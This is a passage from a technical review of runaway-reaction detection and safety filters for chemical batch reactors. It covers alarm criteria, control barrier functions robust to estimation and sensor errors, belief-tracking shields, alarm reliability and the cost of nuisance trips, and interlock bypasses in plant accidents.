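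The device also monitored about 150 production batches at a Rohm and Haas plant in Italy and 16 at Esteve Quimica in Spain, reportedly without false alarms. With about 166 batches, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1.8% per batch at 95% confidence. At that rate, a laboratory running 20 reactions a day would have a false alarm about every three days. These were normal production batches, so they tested only for false alarms, and the runaway tests took place elsewhere.

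In a separate industrial recording of a reaction that suddenly sped up, the alarm came 25 minutes before the recording ended. This figure is a poor measure of the warning time because the plant recorded only one temperature every five minutes and the recording may not have ended at the peak.

After the plant trials, the developers changed the algorithm to reduce noise. They also removed the jacket temperature from the calculation, because the plant sometimes used the same coolant for other purposes. They tested the new version on experiments they already had, and algorithms tend to perform better on data that guided their design than on new data. The engineering company Segibo turned the device into a commercial product, but Cusco and colleagues report that industry was slow to adopt it.

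### What noise does to the alarms

Maestri, Omodeo Salè and Rota (2021), in *Early warning monitoring of exothermic batch reactions*, write instead that noise caused false alarms at industrial scale and that this limited the use of these methods. They cite HSE's *RR530*, a report on AWARD's pilot and large-scale tests. HSE's published summary does not mention false alarms. Cusco, who co-wrote the report, is also the first author of the overview that reports no false alarms.

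An independent experiment supports the concern about noise. In *Investigation of models for online runaway detection*, Schmidt, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) ran 16 tests with acetic anhydride and methanol in a 1.7-litre calorimeter. They applied three alarms to unsmoothed measurements, initially using the published threshold of zero. Small temperature fluctuations set off all three so often that a normal run looked almost the same as a runaway.

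The team then heated and cooled the vessel with only water in it and used the results to raise the thresholds. The table compares a normal run, in which they changed the temperature several times, with a runaway that they caused by switching off the thermostat:

| Alarm | False alarms in the normal run, threshold of zero | After raising the threshold | Correct alarms in the runaway |
|---|---|---|---|
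| Thomas and Bowes | 935 | 246 | 100 of 210 |
| Hub and Jones | 824 | 29 | 99 of 110 |
| Divergence | 2,921 | 5 | 9 of 11 |

The divergence alarm had the fewest false alarms after the adjustment, but it was slow. The runaway took about six minutes to reach its peak of 156 °C, and the alarm came only 72 seconds before that. The Hub and Jones method gave a warning 42 seconds after the thermostat stopped, more than five minutes before the peak. These figures come from one normal run and one runaway, with a reaction of one particular speed.

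Kouhili and colleagues favoured the divergence criterion because they expected noise to affect it less. In their simulated cooling failures, the divergence alarm took 65 seconds on average to respond, compared with 38 for the acceleration alarm. But the simulated noise was low, and on real measurements from Schmidt and colleagues, the unadjusted divergence alarm produced three times as many false alarms as either of the other two alarms.

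Molga and Lewak (2012) got better results with a real runaway in *Numerical and Experimental Comparison of On-line Methods*. They fed water into acetic anhydride for 1,918 seconds, and the temperature peaked about 2,300 seconds after the start. The divergence alarm went off at 1,000 seconds, when almost half of the water was still in its tank, so stopping the pump then would have made a large difference.

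Molga and Lewak also tested a small neural network that used recent temperatures and feed rates to predict how far the contents would be above the temperature expected in a safe run. After training on experimental data for this reaction, it gave its warning at about 2,000 seconds, when the feed had already finished and the peak was only about 300 seconds away. They give no false-alarm counts for any of the methods.

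### Attempts to make the alarm more reliable

One remedy is to bring back a model without assuming that it is the right one. Nomen, Sempere and colleagues (2005), in *Implementation of Multi-Kalman Filter to detect Runaway Situations and Recover Control*, ran two Kalman filters in parallel, each with a different reaction scheme. Bayes' theorem updates the probability of each scheme:

new probability ∝ old probability × likelihood of the latest residual

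Suppose two schemes each start with a probability of 50%. If the next measurement matches one scheme's prediction exactly and differs from the other's by two standard deviations, the probability of the matching scheme rises to 88%. The software then calculates the divergence from the equations of the more probable scheme, which avoids taking derivatives of a noisy signal.

In the simulation, the probability of the correct scheme quickly approached 100%. When the divergence turned positive, lowering the jacket temperature from 300 to 298 K was enough to make it negative again. Nomen and colleagues conclude that the Kalman filter removes all false alarms. However, their measurements included composition as well as temperature, and both schemes predicted almost the same temperatures, so composition must have provided most of the information that distinguished them. The correct scheme was also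 one of the two candidates, and if neither had been correct, their probabilities would still have added up to 100%.

*Thermal stability criterion integrated in model predictive control for batch reactors* revises the divergence criterion and builds it into a controller that uses a model to plan ahead. The revised criterion classified several batch reactions more reliably than the original. The controller uses it to raise the temperature as far as stability allows, which shortens the batch. Because the criterion is part of the controller, an error in the model could affect both the plan and the stability check.

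Maestri and colleagues chose a simpler quantity, the share of the reaction heat that the cooling removes:

Ψ = 100% × heat removed / (heat removed + C dT/dt)

If the jacket in the running example removes 50 W while the contents warm at 0.05 K/s, half of the heat stays in the vessel and Ψ is 50%. Maestri and colleagues treat a fall below 50% as a warning, though they call this value arbitrary. They tested it on a polymerisation of acrylic acid in a 20 m³ reactor, with too much catalyst, too much monomer or cooling water that was too warm. In all three cases Ψ fell below 50% before the temperature peaked. The peaks were around 80 °C or higher, compared with 50 °C in a normal batch, and came at least 10 minutes after the reaction started. The toluene solvent would not have boiled even without cooling, so the team could let these faults continue without intervening.

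To avoid stopping harmless batches, the method raises the alarm only if T_cf is also above the permitted temperature. It needs the coolant's flow rate and temperature rise, the heat capacity of the contents and the heat of reaction, but not the kinetics. It is therefore closer to a heat balance than to an alarm based on temperature alone.

An additional sensor can also give an earlier warning. Ampelli, Casson and Maschio (2013), in *An Integrated Approach for the Early Detection of Runaway Reactions*, added acetic anhydride to methanol and sulfuric acid in a half-litre reactor. Mixing the liquids absorbed heat and cooled them by about 3 K, so the temperature readings did not show the start of the reaction. The phase-space alarm took about 25 seconds to go off with temperatures alone and about 10 seconds when it also used ultraviolet absorption to follow the reaction. The ultraviolet signal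 was much noisier, and the probe is unsuitable for cloudy mixtures.

### Stable but dangerous

A negative divergence does not mean that the vessel could survive a cooling failure. If the reaction in the running example never starts, k is zero and the divergence is −0.005 per second however much reagent the pump adds, so even a perfect temperature alarm would not go off.

The same can happen when the reaction is merely slow. In the run at 40 °C, as much as 80 kJ can accumulate by the end of the feed, yet the divergence is −0.002 because the jacket removes heat faster than the feedback can build up. If the cooling then fails, the divergence immediately becomes positive, but the feed has already finished, so stopping the pump no longer helps. The filter would have to restore the cooling, inject an inhibitor or dump the contents into a cold tank, and many laboratory reactors aren't equipped to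 do any of these. A limit on T_cf would have stopped the pump after 26 minutes of the 40-minute feed, while the temperature was still steady.

A temperature alarm can still detect dangers that T_cf leaves out, such as an unknown decomposition or a steam leak into the jacket, because a thermometer responds to heat from any source. If the temperature rise starts to accelerate while the calculated accumulation is low, the filter can stop the feed and call for full cooling before anyone has identified the heat source.

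## What can be guaranteed when the filter acts on an estimate?

A filter that stops the pump when the calculated T_cf reaches 100 °C is only as good as the calculation. A stronger guarantee needs a rule that slows the pump before T_cf gets there, and a proof that the rule still works when the filter's numbers are wrong by a limited amount. Most such proofs use a control barrier function. This is a number h, calculated from the state, that is positive while the process is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. The filter passes only commands that satisfy

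dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant that the designer chooses. Far from the limit, h may fall quickly. At the limit, it may not fall at all. Even at the fastest permitted fall, h shrinks by 63% every 1/α seconds and never reaches zero, so a process that starts safe stays safe.

In many systems, the rate of change of h has one part that the command does not influence, called the drift, and one part proportional to the command u. The condition then reads

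drift(x) + effect(x) × u ≥ −αh(x)

and the filter looks for the command closest to the requested one that satisfies it. All three functions depend on x, the true state. In a real controller, the software inserts the estimate instead. The calculation runs exactly as before, but the proof no longer covers it.

### A feed limit for the running example

For the vessel in the running example, a natural choice is h = 100 °C − T_cf. T_cf is the temperature T plus Q_acc/C, so its rate of change has two parts. The contents warm at the rate (q_rx − q_ex)/C, where q_ex is the heat that the jacket removes. The accumulation grows at the rate q_feed − q_rx, where q_feed is the potential heat that the pump adds per second. Together they give

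C dT_cf/dt = (q_rx − q_ex) + (q_feed − q_rx) = q_feed − q_ex

The reaction rate cancels. A reaction only turns potential heat into actual heat, and T_cf counts both. The barrier condition becomes a limit on the feed:

q_feed ≤ q_ex + Cαh

If α is 0.001 per second, Cα is 1 W/K. When T_cf is 80 °C, h is 20 K. With the jacket removing 50 W, the limit is then 70 W, so the filter allows the normal feed of 50 W.

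The limit also works if the reaction never starts. The jacket then removes no heat, so the limit begins at 40 W and falls as reagent accumulates. After 13 minutes and 20 seconds, when an unfiltered pump would have used up the 40 kJ margin, the filtered pump has delivered 22 kJ. The total then approaches 40 kJ ever more slowly, and the filter does not need to detect that the reaction has not started.

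Suppose the filter calculates a T_cf of 80 °C when the true value is 95 °C, and this 15 K error stays constant. The filter allows 70 W, although the correct limit is 55 W. If the pump uses the full allowance and the jacket keeps removing 50 W, the true T_cf passes 100 °C in just under five minutes and rises towards 115 °C. The calculated value stays below 100 °C throughout.

The remedy is to use the worst value that the uncertainty allows. If T_cf may be 15 K higher than calculated, h may be as low as 5 K, and the limit drops to 55 W. If q_ex is also uncertain by 10%, the jacket may be removing only 45 W, and the limit drops to 50 W, which is the normal feed rate.

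This caution slows the feed. With perfect knowledge, the barrier condition slows the pump for the first two minutes and adds about 11 seconds to the 40-minute feed. With both uncertainties present throughout, the pump starts at 25 W, takes almost 14 minutes to reach 50 W, and finishes nearly three minutes late. If T_cf is uncertain by 20 K or more, the pump never reaches its normal rate, and at 40 K it cannot start.

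The two uncertainties often have the same cause. With the deposit on the vessel wall, the filter calculated a T_cf of 70 °C instead of 80 °C and a heat flow of 62.5 W instead of 50 W, so it would allow 92.5 W when the correct limit is 70 W. The error also grows. Because the filter overestimates the heat removed by 12.5 W, the calculated T_cf falls a further 0.75 K below the true value every minute, and a bound that held at the start of the feed can fail before the end.

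For the guarantee to hold, the filter must also have the correct heat capacity and heat of reaction, or use their worst plausible values. The pump has to respond quickly and deliver the amount shown in its log. The contents have to be mixed, and no heat may come from a side reaction or a steam leak. The filter also has to control the jacket. If the jacket is 10 K hotter than the contents, it adds 50 W, and at h = 20 K the limit becomes −30 W, which cannot be met even by stopping the pump.

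### An allowance for a known error

Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, apply the same kind of allowance to more complicated systems. Their filter evaluates the condition at the estimate x̂ and adds a penalty:

drift(x̂) + effect(x̂) × u − (a + b|u|) ≥ −αh(x̂)

To get a, the designer multiplies the largest possible error in the estimate by the steepest rates at which the drift and αh can change with the state. To get b, the designer multiplies the same error by the steepest rate at which the effect of the command can change with the state. In the running example, a lowers the limit by 15 W for the error in T_cf and 5 W for the error in q_ex. Each joule of feed raises T_cf by the same amount in any state, so b is zero and the limit is again 70 − 20 = 50 W. For curved functions, the steepest slope anywhere usually overstates the error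 at a particular point, so the filter restricts the command more than necessary.

Cosner and colleagues tested the method on a Segway, a two-wheeled self-balancing vehicle, which had to stay within 2 m of its starting point. The Segway estimated its position with a camera, and the team used motion capture to establish that the error stayed below 0.4 m. With an ordinary filter, the vehicle crossed the limit after 6.7 seconds, although its estimated position stayed inside. With the allowance, the actual and estimated positions both stayed inside. The guarantee could still fail, because the team found some of the steepest slopes by sampling states in simulation, which can miss steeper ones.

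The method may also fail to find any permitted command. Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, point out that a system can have an ordinary barrier function but no measurement-robust one. Their alternative needs no error bound to build:

drift(x̂) + effect(x̂) × u + αh(x̂) ≥ γ₁|effect(x̂)| + γ₂|effect(x̂)|²

The designer chooses the constants γ₁ and γ₂. If the error is small enough, the original limit holds. If it is larger, up to a second threshold, the process may cross the limit, but only by a distance that the designer can calculate from the theory.

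In the running example, the right-hand side amounts to subtracting a fixed number of watts from the limit. With 15 W subtracted, the original limit holds for errors in T_cf of up to 15 K, assuming that q_ex is correct. If the error is 20 K, T_cf can reach at most 105 °C. The chemist still needs a bound on the error to know which guarantee applies. If the chemist knows only that the error is between 10 and 40 K, the guarantee is only that T_cf will stay below 125 °C, which may be well into the range where a decomposition runs away.

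Nanayakkara and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that had to stay in a corridor while following a route partly outside it. An ordinary filter failed with an error of 0.1 in each part of the state estimate. A filter with large constants kept the robot safe, but at that error level the robot stayed near the middle of the corridor and hardly followed the route. Constants that are too large can reduce safety, because they make the command change sharply with small changes in the estimate. The proof that such a filter always exists assumes commands without limits, but a pump has a maximum rate and cannot take reagent back.

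### Bounds that shrink during the run

An observer-based filter gets its bound on the estimation error from the estimator's equations. If the designer can prove that the error shrinks at a certain rate, the filter's allowance for that error can shrink with it, and the filter becomes less restrictive over time.

Suppose an estimator for the running example simulates the reaction, in which the reagent lasts five minutes on average. It starts with an error of 10 kJ because some reagent was left over from an earlier run. As that reagent reacts, the error falls to 3.7 kJ after five minutes and 0.5 kJ after fifteen, so the filter could reduce its allowance in T_cf from 10 K to 0.5 K. But if the reaction has stalled, the leftover reagent stays in the vessel while the calculated bound keeps shrinking. The filter would then permit more feed based on a proof that wrongly assumes the reaction is proceeding.

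A moving bound is also at the centre of output-feedback backup filters, which van Wijk, Molnar and colleagues (2026), in *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions*, developed for systems with limited commands. A backup filter passes a command only if a prepared fallback could still bring the system safely into a small region where it can remain. To check this, the software simulates the fallback for a fixed time ahead. It can start the simulation only from the estimate, so it surrounds the predicted path with a tube wide enough to contain the true one, and requires the whole tube to be safe. For a general nonlinear system, the tube's radius is

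initial error bound × e^(Lτ)

where τ is the time ahead and L depends on how strongly the dynamics amplify differences.

A runaway strongly amplifies temperature errors. With 40 kJ accumulated at 60 °C and no cooling, a small temperature difference grows by roughly 1% per second at first. An error of 1 K would become 6 K in a three-minute prediction and 20 K in a five-minute one. A filter that relied on such predictions would soon have no margin left. T_cf avoids this problem because it cannot rise while the pump is stopped and the jacket is no warmer than the contents, whatever the reaction does.

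The method also requires a fallback that keeps the system in its small region despite estimation errors. The filter can switch to this fallback when the optimisation finds no answer, so it always has a safe command available. van Wijk and colleagues simulated a simple moving mass, predicting 2 seconds ahead, and a spacecraft with a maximum rotation rate, predicting 3 seconds ahead. The spacecraft exceeded its maximum rate with an ordinary backup filter but stayed within it with the new one. The researchers deliberately left out errors in the model of the system, which may be the largest errors in a chemistry laboratory.

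### Protecting every possible state

A set-based filter applies the barrier condition to every state that the uncertainty allows and passes only commands that are safe for all of them. *Safety Filtering for Systems with Perception Models Subject to Adversarial Attacks*, by Rober and Rose, describes GUARDIAN, which does this for estimates from a neural network. Neural network verification software calculates how far the estimate could move if someone disturbed the input, for instance by altering a camera image. A second calculation then adjusts the command so that it is safe across that range. GUARDIAN was tested numerically. If a neural network estimated concentrations from spectra, such a bound would cover small disturbances of a spectrum, but it would not show that the estimate is correct for a mixture that was not in the training data.

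Set-based filters work poorly when different possible states require opposite commands. A robot that may be slightly left or right of an obstacle's centre has no single turn that suits both cases, so it slows down or stops. Similarly, in the ESCIS sulfonation, where 140 °C was the right choice, a filter that could not determine whether the vessel was too cold or too hot would have no safe command for the heater, although it could still stop the feed. The running example has no such conflict as long as the filter controls only the pump, because less feed is safer in every possible state.

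Rober, Jia and How (2026), in *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, look for a middle way. Their first filter uses the worst case for the part that the command does not influence, but evaluates the effect of the command only at the estimate:

lowest possible value of [drift(s) + αh(s)] + effect(x̂) × u ≥ 0

where s ranges over all possible states. The only remaining danger is that the command has a different effect in the true state. Once the filter has chosen a command, it can calculate how much this could matter and certify the command if enough margin remains.

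In the running example, this filter allows 50 W, and the certificate always succeeds because the feed has the same effect in every state. But if the heat of reaction is uncertain and the filter's value may be 16% too low, a feed it calculates as 50 W could really be 59.5 W. The certificate would then fail, and the pump would have to slow to a nominal 42 W.

The second filter replaces the worst-case calculation with a margin learned by a neural network. The network first learns to imitate the first filter. Further training on simulated runs then reduces the margin wherever the true state stays safe without it. Rober and colleagues state that this filter has no formal guarantee.

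They compared the filters on a simulated drone that had to fly past an obstacle. The error level in the table sets the size of the estimation errors. In a simpler test on a flat surface, a level of 0.3 meant position errors of up to 0.3 m around an obstacle with a radius of 0.25 m. Each percentage comes from 1,000 simulated flights:

| Filter | Unsafe at error level 0.1 | Unsafe at error level 0.3 | Computing time per step |
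|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary barrier function | 0.1% | 17.7% | 0.47 ms |
| Fixed margin, small | 0% | 15.5% | 0.51 ms |
| Fixed margin, large | 0% | 3.8% | 0.59 ms |
| Margin that adapts to the error | 0% | 15.7% | 0.54 ms |
| Every possible state | 0% | 0% | 45.28 ms |
| Worst-case drift | 0% | 0% | 2.27 ms |
| Learned margin | 0% | 0% | 0.57 ms |

Every robust filter was safe when estimation errors were small, but margins of the kind that Nanayakkara and colleagues propose often failed when the errors were larger. The filter that protected every possible state was safe but slow to compute, at 45 ms per step, and 2 to 3% of its flights did not reach the goal in time. That delay would be no obstacle for a reactor, where the temperature changes over seconds.

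Rober and colleagues also tested the learned margin on a four-legged robot that had to walk past two obstacles. The robot underestimated the distance it had walked by up to 18%, and the team added a sideways error of 15 cm. The robot stayed safe in 7 of 10 trials with an ordinary filter and in all 10 with the learned margin. Ten successes are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence. The team had seen the 18% error in earlier runs and set the filter's error bound to cover it. Training such a margin for a reactor would require a simulator of the reaction, which a laboratory does not have on the first day of a new synthesis.

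### Shields that track what may have happened

Many laboratory hazards depend on discrete facts, such as whether the solvent is in the vessel. For these, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) uses a shield that tracks every state the system could be in, as the shield for late observations does. The shield allows an action only if the action is safe in all of those states and every possible outcome leaves a safe way to continue.

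In a recipe like the one at Corden Pharma, solvent has to go in before a reactive chloride. After the command to transfer the solvent, the shield's list of possible states contains two, a vessel with solvent and an empty one. The shield blocks the chloride because adding it to an empty vessel would be dangerous. Weighing the vessel is safe in both states, and if the balance shows the added mass, the shield removes the empty vessel from the list and allows the chloride.

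Carr and colleagues prove that the shield keeps the real system out of the forbidden states if its model includes every transition that can occur. The model does not need the transitions' probabilities. Extra transitions only make the shield more cautious, but a missing one removes the guarantee. For example, if the model includes a complete failure of the transfer but not a half delivery, the proof does not cover a half-filled vessel.

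Instead of a list of possible states, a filter can keep a belief, which gives each state a probability. Suppose 1% of transfers fail and the balance misses 5% of those failures. After a normal reading, the probability of an empty vessel is about 0.05%, so a laboratory that accepts a risk of 0.1% could continue. Carr and colleagues require a probability of zero, so their shield keeps the empty vessel on the list and continues to block the chloride. The designer can remove the empty vessel from the list only by declaring that the balance cannot miss a complete failure. A rule based on probabilities is less restrictive, but it requires measured failure rates.

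The list can also become very long. If each of ten transfers may have failed, there are 1,024 possible states, and the number of different lists has more than 300 digits. Carr and colleagues use a logic solver to find the safe lists without writing them all out, but in the worst case the computing time still grows exponentially with the size of the model. Because a shield that only avoids bad states can end up blocking every action, they also require that the system can still reach its goal, which in the example means planning a weighing step before the chloride. Learning agents that received the list as extra information but had no shield still took unsafe actions.

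### When a sensor may be lying

All these filters need a bound on the estimation error, and a failed sensor can make the error exceed that bound. One response is to run several estimators that each leave out some of the measurements, so that if one thermometer fails, at least one estimator does not use it. Ballotta, Peruffo and colleagues (2025), in *Fault detection via output-based barrier functions*, attribute a barrier-function filter of this type to Clark, Li and Zhang (2020), and note that the computation it needs grows with the number of possible combinations of faulty sensors.

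In the method from *Secure Safety Filter* (Tan, Sundar and colleagues, 2025), the designer assumes that at most s of the p sensors are faulty. At every step, the software looks for a state that fits the recent commands and the recent readings from each group of p − s sensors. If no state fits a group's readings within the known noise, the group contains a faulty sensor and the software discards the group. It then chooses a command that satisfies the barrier condition for every state found from the remaining groups, so it never has to identify which sensors are faulty.

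The number of groups is

p! / (s! (p − s)!)

With eight sensors, this gives 8 groups for one fault, 28 for two and 56 for three. With twenty sensors and five faults, it gives 15,504.

Suppose the running example has two thermometers in the contents, and they have read 60 and 65 °C throughout the first half of the feed. If the second one is right, the contents have been 11.7 K warmer than the jacket on average, and the jacket has removed 70 kJ. The pump has delivered only enough reactant to release 60 kJ, so the filter can discard the 65 °C reading. But if UA may be as low as 4 W/K, the jacket may have removed only 56 kJ, and both readings remain possible. If the first thermometer is right and UA is 4 W/K, the reaction has released 32 kJ, so the filter has to allow for 28 kJ of accumulation and a T_cf of 88 °C.

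The method requires that if any s sensors drop out, the rest can still determine the state. A small reactor with a single jacket thermometer does not meet this condition, because without that thermometer there is no heat balance and no estimate of the accumulation. Every sensor that a single event can affect also counts toward s, so a deposit that distorts both the heat balance and an infrared probe counts as two faults.

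Tan and colleagues flew a drone that had to stay within 3 m of a centre point in two directions, and falsified one of its position signals in four ways. An ordinary filter let the drone leave the permitted area in three of the four tests, while the new filter kept it inside in all of them. However, the two position signals were copies of one estimate, so the tests did not include the disagreements that two real instruments would show. The proof also assumes that a permitted command always exists, which is hard to verify. When the software found none, it commanded the drone to hover, but a reactor with accumulated reagent cannot be paused in this way.

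Ballotta and colleagues use a barrier function to detect faults. Their detector calculates a single number from the measurements and raises an alarm when that number changes in a way a healthy system could not produce. Within a certain region, the alarm comes at least a chosen number of time steps before the system can become unsafe, as long as noise and faults stay within assumed bounds. In a simulated linear system with normally distributed noise, which has no strict bound, the detector detected faults after 2.8 steps on average, compared with 18.4 for a test based on a Kalman filter. However, it raised false alarms in 12.9% of cases, compared with 1.5% for the Kalman filter test.

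They also simulated three connected water tanks, with sensors measuring all three levels directly. When a fault opened one inlet fully, the alarm went off before the levels had changed much. Ballotta and colleagues write that the method cannot work if a quantity that matters for safety has no influence on the measurements. Unreacted reagent in a stalled reaction, for example, has no influence on the temperatures.

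### From robots to reactors

None of these works reports a test on a chemical reactor. The physical tests used a Segway, a walking robot and a drone. The water tanks come closest to process equipment. Ballotta and colleagues also mention a barrier function for lithium-ion battery cells, which can overheat much like a reactor. The feed controller of Ubrich and colleagues ran on a real reaction, but without a proven bound on the error in T_cf.

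The feed limit requires simpler mathematics than most robots do. The pump has one safe direction, the reaction rate cancels, and each calculation can take seconds. In this example, the measurement-robust filter, the worst-case drift and the protection of every possible state all give the same 50 W, so the choice among them matters much less than the 15 K and the 10% used as inputs.

Those two numbers are easier to find for a robot. Cosner and colleagues could compare the Segway's estimated position with a motion-capture system, and the result applied to every later run of the same vehicle in similar conditions. A chemist can compare a heat balance with spectra or samples, but the result applies only to that reaction in that vessel. Even for a familiar reaction, a later error can exceed a bound based on earlier runs. If a laboratory repeats a reaction 19 times and takes the largest error as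 the bound, the error in the next run has a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding it, provided that the runs are alike. A new reaction has no earlier runs from which to set a bound.

The amount of unreacted reagent in a vessel that started with none can never exceed the amount added. A filter that assumes nothing has reacted can therefore base its guarantee on a reliable pump log, an upper limit for the heat of reaction, a lower limit for the heat capacity and a vessel that started without leftover reagent. In the running example, this filter would let the pump deliver enough reagent to release 40 kJ, a third of the charge. A laboratory that wants this guarantee for an untested reaction can run it with a third of the reagent in the same amount of solvent.

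## When should the filter trust, cross-check or distrust its picture of the process?

A robust margin protects the vessel only while the error in the state estimate stays within the assumed bound. The filter therefore has to evaluate both the estimate and the command before each command. Depending on the evidence, it can use the estimate as is, use it only after a check or with a wider margin, or not use it at all.

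### A rule with three outcomes

This table applies the choice to a feed command in the running example. The limits are illustrative, and a laboratory would have to set its own for each vessel.

| Evidence | Act on the estimate | Check first or widen the margin | Do not rely on the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age of the temperature readings | Under 10 s | 10 to 60 s | Over 60 s, or unknown |
| Sensor diagnostics | No warning | A warning on a sensor that has a healthy duplicate | A necessary reading is missing, frozen or out of range |
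| Residual in the jacket temperature | Under 1 K | 1 to 3 K | Over 3 K |
| Accumulation from the heat balance and from a spectrum | Within 5 kJ | 5 to 15 kJ apart | Over 15 kJ apart |
| Uncertainty in T_cf | Under 5 K | 5 to 20 K | Over 20 K |
| Conditions | Same reaction, vessel and temperature range as earlier runs | Slightly different temperature or batch size | New reaction or solvent |

The worst row determines how far the filter should trust its picture, because good evidence of one kind cannot make up for bad evidence of another. For example, a reading only two seconds old is still unreliable if the thermometer has drifted. The filter should use the spectrum only if it passes its validity tests. The last row matters because the other limits come from earlier runs and may not suit a new reaction. *Safe-SDL* borrows the term "operational design domain" from self-driving cars to describe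 the conditions in which a system is meant to work. It writes the domain as a list of inequalities, so that software can check whether the laboratory is still inside it.

Suppose the feed is halfway through and the heat balance gives an accumulation of 20 kJ. If the spectrum also gives 20 kJ, T_cf is 80 °C and the filter can pass a request for five more minutes of feed. If the spectrum gives 30 kJ, the filter can use the higher value, which allows only 3 minutes and 20 seconds more. It can also pause the pump and measure how quickly the heat release decays.

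If the jacket thermometer then fails, the filter has no heat balance to compare with the spectrum, so it assumes that nothing has reacted. The pump has already delivered enough reagent to release 60 kJ, which is more than the 40 kJ limit, so the filter blocks any further feed. If the thermometer had failed after 15 kJ, the filter would have let the pump add another 25 kJ.

Six tests also produce more false warnings than one. If each test gives a warning for 1% of harmless commands, independently of the others, about 6% of harmless commands will trigger at least one warning. That rate is acceptable if the filter responds by reading a sensor again, but not if a chemist has to come to the laboratory each time.

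### How much one alarm proves

Suppose a real excursion, in which T_cf truly exceeds its limit, occurs in 0.1% of runs. A sensor fault without an excursion occurs in 2%. An alarm sounds in 95% of the runs with either problem and in 1% of normal runs. A second alarm uses different sensors and sounds in 95% of excursions and 1% of all other runs. All of these inputs are made up. For 100,000 runs they give the following counts:

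| Type of run | Number of runs | First alarm sounds | Both alarms sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real excursion | 100 | 95 | 90 |
| Sensor fault only | 2,000 | 1,900 | 19 |
| Normal | 97,900 | 979 | 10 |
| Total | 100,000 | 2,974 | 119 |

After the first alarm, the probability of a real excursion is 95 in 2,974, or about 3%. After both, it is 90 in 119, or about 76%.

The second figure is correct only if the alarms are independent. If both used the same thermometer, a fault that set off one would usually set off the other. If the chance of this were 95%, two alarms together would raise the probability to less than 5%.

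A 76% chance may seem like the least a chemist should demand before abandoning a batch. But the decision also depends on the costs. If p is the probability of a real excursion, the filter should stop the run when

p × cost of an accident > (1 − p) × cost of a needless stop

If an accident is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, stopping is justified whenever p, the probability of an excursion, is above about 0.1%. After the first alarm, p is 3%, which is already enough. The calculation assumes that every excursion leads to an accident if the run continues, and that stopping always prevents it.

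When an accident is this much worse than a needless stop, the second alarm cannot change the decision. Even if it stays silent, p falls only to 0.17%, which is still above the 0.1% threshold. The second alarm becomes useful when an accident is less than about 600 times as bad as a needless stop, because its silence then justifies continuing. In general, a check is worth waiting for only if one of its possible results would lead to a different action. The filter also needs a safe way to wait, which in the running example means pausing the pump.

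Faulty sensors cause almost two thirds of the first alarms. If better maintenance cut sensor faults from 2% of runs to 0.2%, alarms would fall from 2,974 to 1,282 and the filter would still catch the same 95 excursions. Raising the alarm threshold would also reduce alarms, but the filter would usually miss some excursions.

### Why frequent stops can make a laboratory less safe

A laboratory that runs 20 reactions a day and stops at every first alarm would stop about three runs every five days, and 97% of these stops would occur without an excursion. Engineers call a shutdown without a real hazard a spurious or nuisance trip. The simple cost calculation is too optimistic because it treats each of these trips as a small, fixed loss.

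A stop can itself cause an accident. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, cite an airbag that inflates while someone is driving and a valve that closes on the outlet of a production separator. They also warn of stress on equipment and a higher risk during the restart; the explosion at the British dye factory followed a restart.

If one needless stop in 1,000 led to an accident, the expected loss from a needless stop would double. The 3% risk after the first alarm would still justify stopping, but if the second alarm stayed silent, the remaining 0.17% risk would no longer be enough.

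The more serious objection is that people ignore or disable a system that interrupts them too often. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) summarises earlier experiments in which operators who learned that an alarm was correct 25%, 50% or 75% of the time responded to about that share of alarms. They also spent more time checking unreliable alarms, which slowed their response. However, air traffic controllers have kept responding to true alerts despite many false ones. The experiments did not test alarms that were correct as little as 3% of the time.

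A filter that stops the pump automatically does not depend on anyone's response, but someone can still switch it off. DGUV, the association of Germany's statutory accident insurers, reports that about 1,000 safety experts estimated that people tamper, permanently or temporarily, with the protective devices on at least 37% of stationary industrial machines. *Playing Dangerously with Fire* (Hofmann, 2022) attributes most tampering to safeguards that do not suit the way the machine works. These are expert estimates about factory machines, but laboratories can abandon safeguards too. The Berlinguette Lab gave up its safety sensors partly because of worries about false alarms.

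An accident at a Bayer CropScience pesticide plant in West Virginia involved a bypass of this kind. The plant decomposed leftover methomyl, an insecticide, in a heated vessel called a residue treater. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011), the contents had to be at about 135 °C so that the methomyl decomposed as it arrived instead of accumulating. Interlocks, which are automatic locks on a control action, kept the feed valve shut until the vessel was hot enough, its pressure low enough and its contents circulating.

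During a startup in August 2008, operators bypassed these safeguards and fed methomyl into a vessel they had not filled with hot solvent. The vessel exploded and two employees died. ISHN, a trade magazine, reports that staff had bypassed the interlock in earlier operations with their managers' knowledge. Simpson's *When Workarounds Backfire* explains that they did so to compensate for an undersized heater. The interlock was correct to prevent the feed, but it got in the way at every startup because the equipment could not easily meet its condition.

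In the invented example, a filter that stops at the first alarm catches 95% of excursions, and one that waits for both alarms catches 90%. If staff switch off the first filter in more than about 5% of runs and never switch off the second, the first catches fewer excursions overall. No published study reports how often staff bypass laboratory filters, so a laboratory would have to record its own bypasses.

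Too many alarms can also hide the important ones. Before a fatal fire at a refinery near Toledo, Ohio, in 2022, operators received 3,712 alarms in nearly 12 hours. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2024) found that these alarms contributed to delays and errors in their response. People can respond to at most 10 alarms in 10 minutes, according to the investigation report quoted by AIHA (2024), an association of workplace health professionals. The Toledo operators received an average of about 52 every 10 minutes, with a peak of 281.

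A filter can avoid much of this by using different thresholds for different actions. It can pause the pump at the first alarm, run its checks and resume if they pass. It can message the chemist only when both alarms sound, which happens in about one run in 840 in the example. A short pause also gives less reason to disable the filter than a lost batch does.

The choice of sensors affects the number of stops as well. Suppose each of three thermometers gives a false trip once in 1,000 hours and technicians take 10 hours to repair it. If any one thermometer can stop the run, a false stop occurs every 333 hours. With two-out-of-three voting, Lundteigen and Rausand's formula for the rate of false stops is

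6 × [(1 − β) × λ]² × t + β × λ

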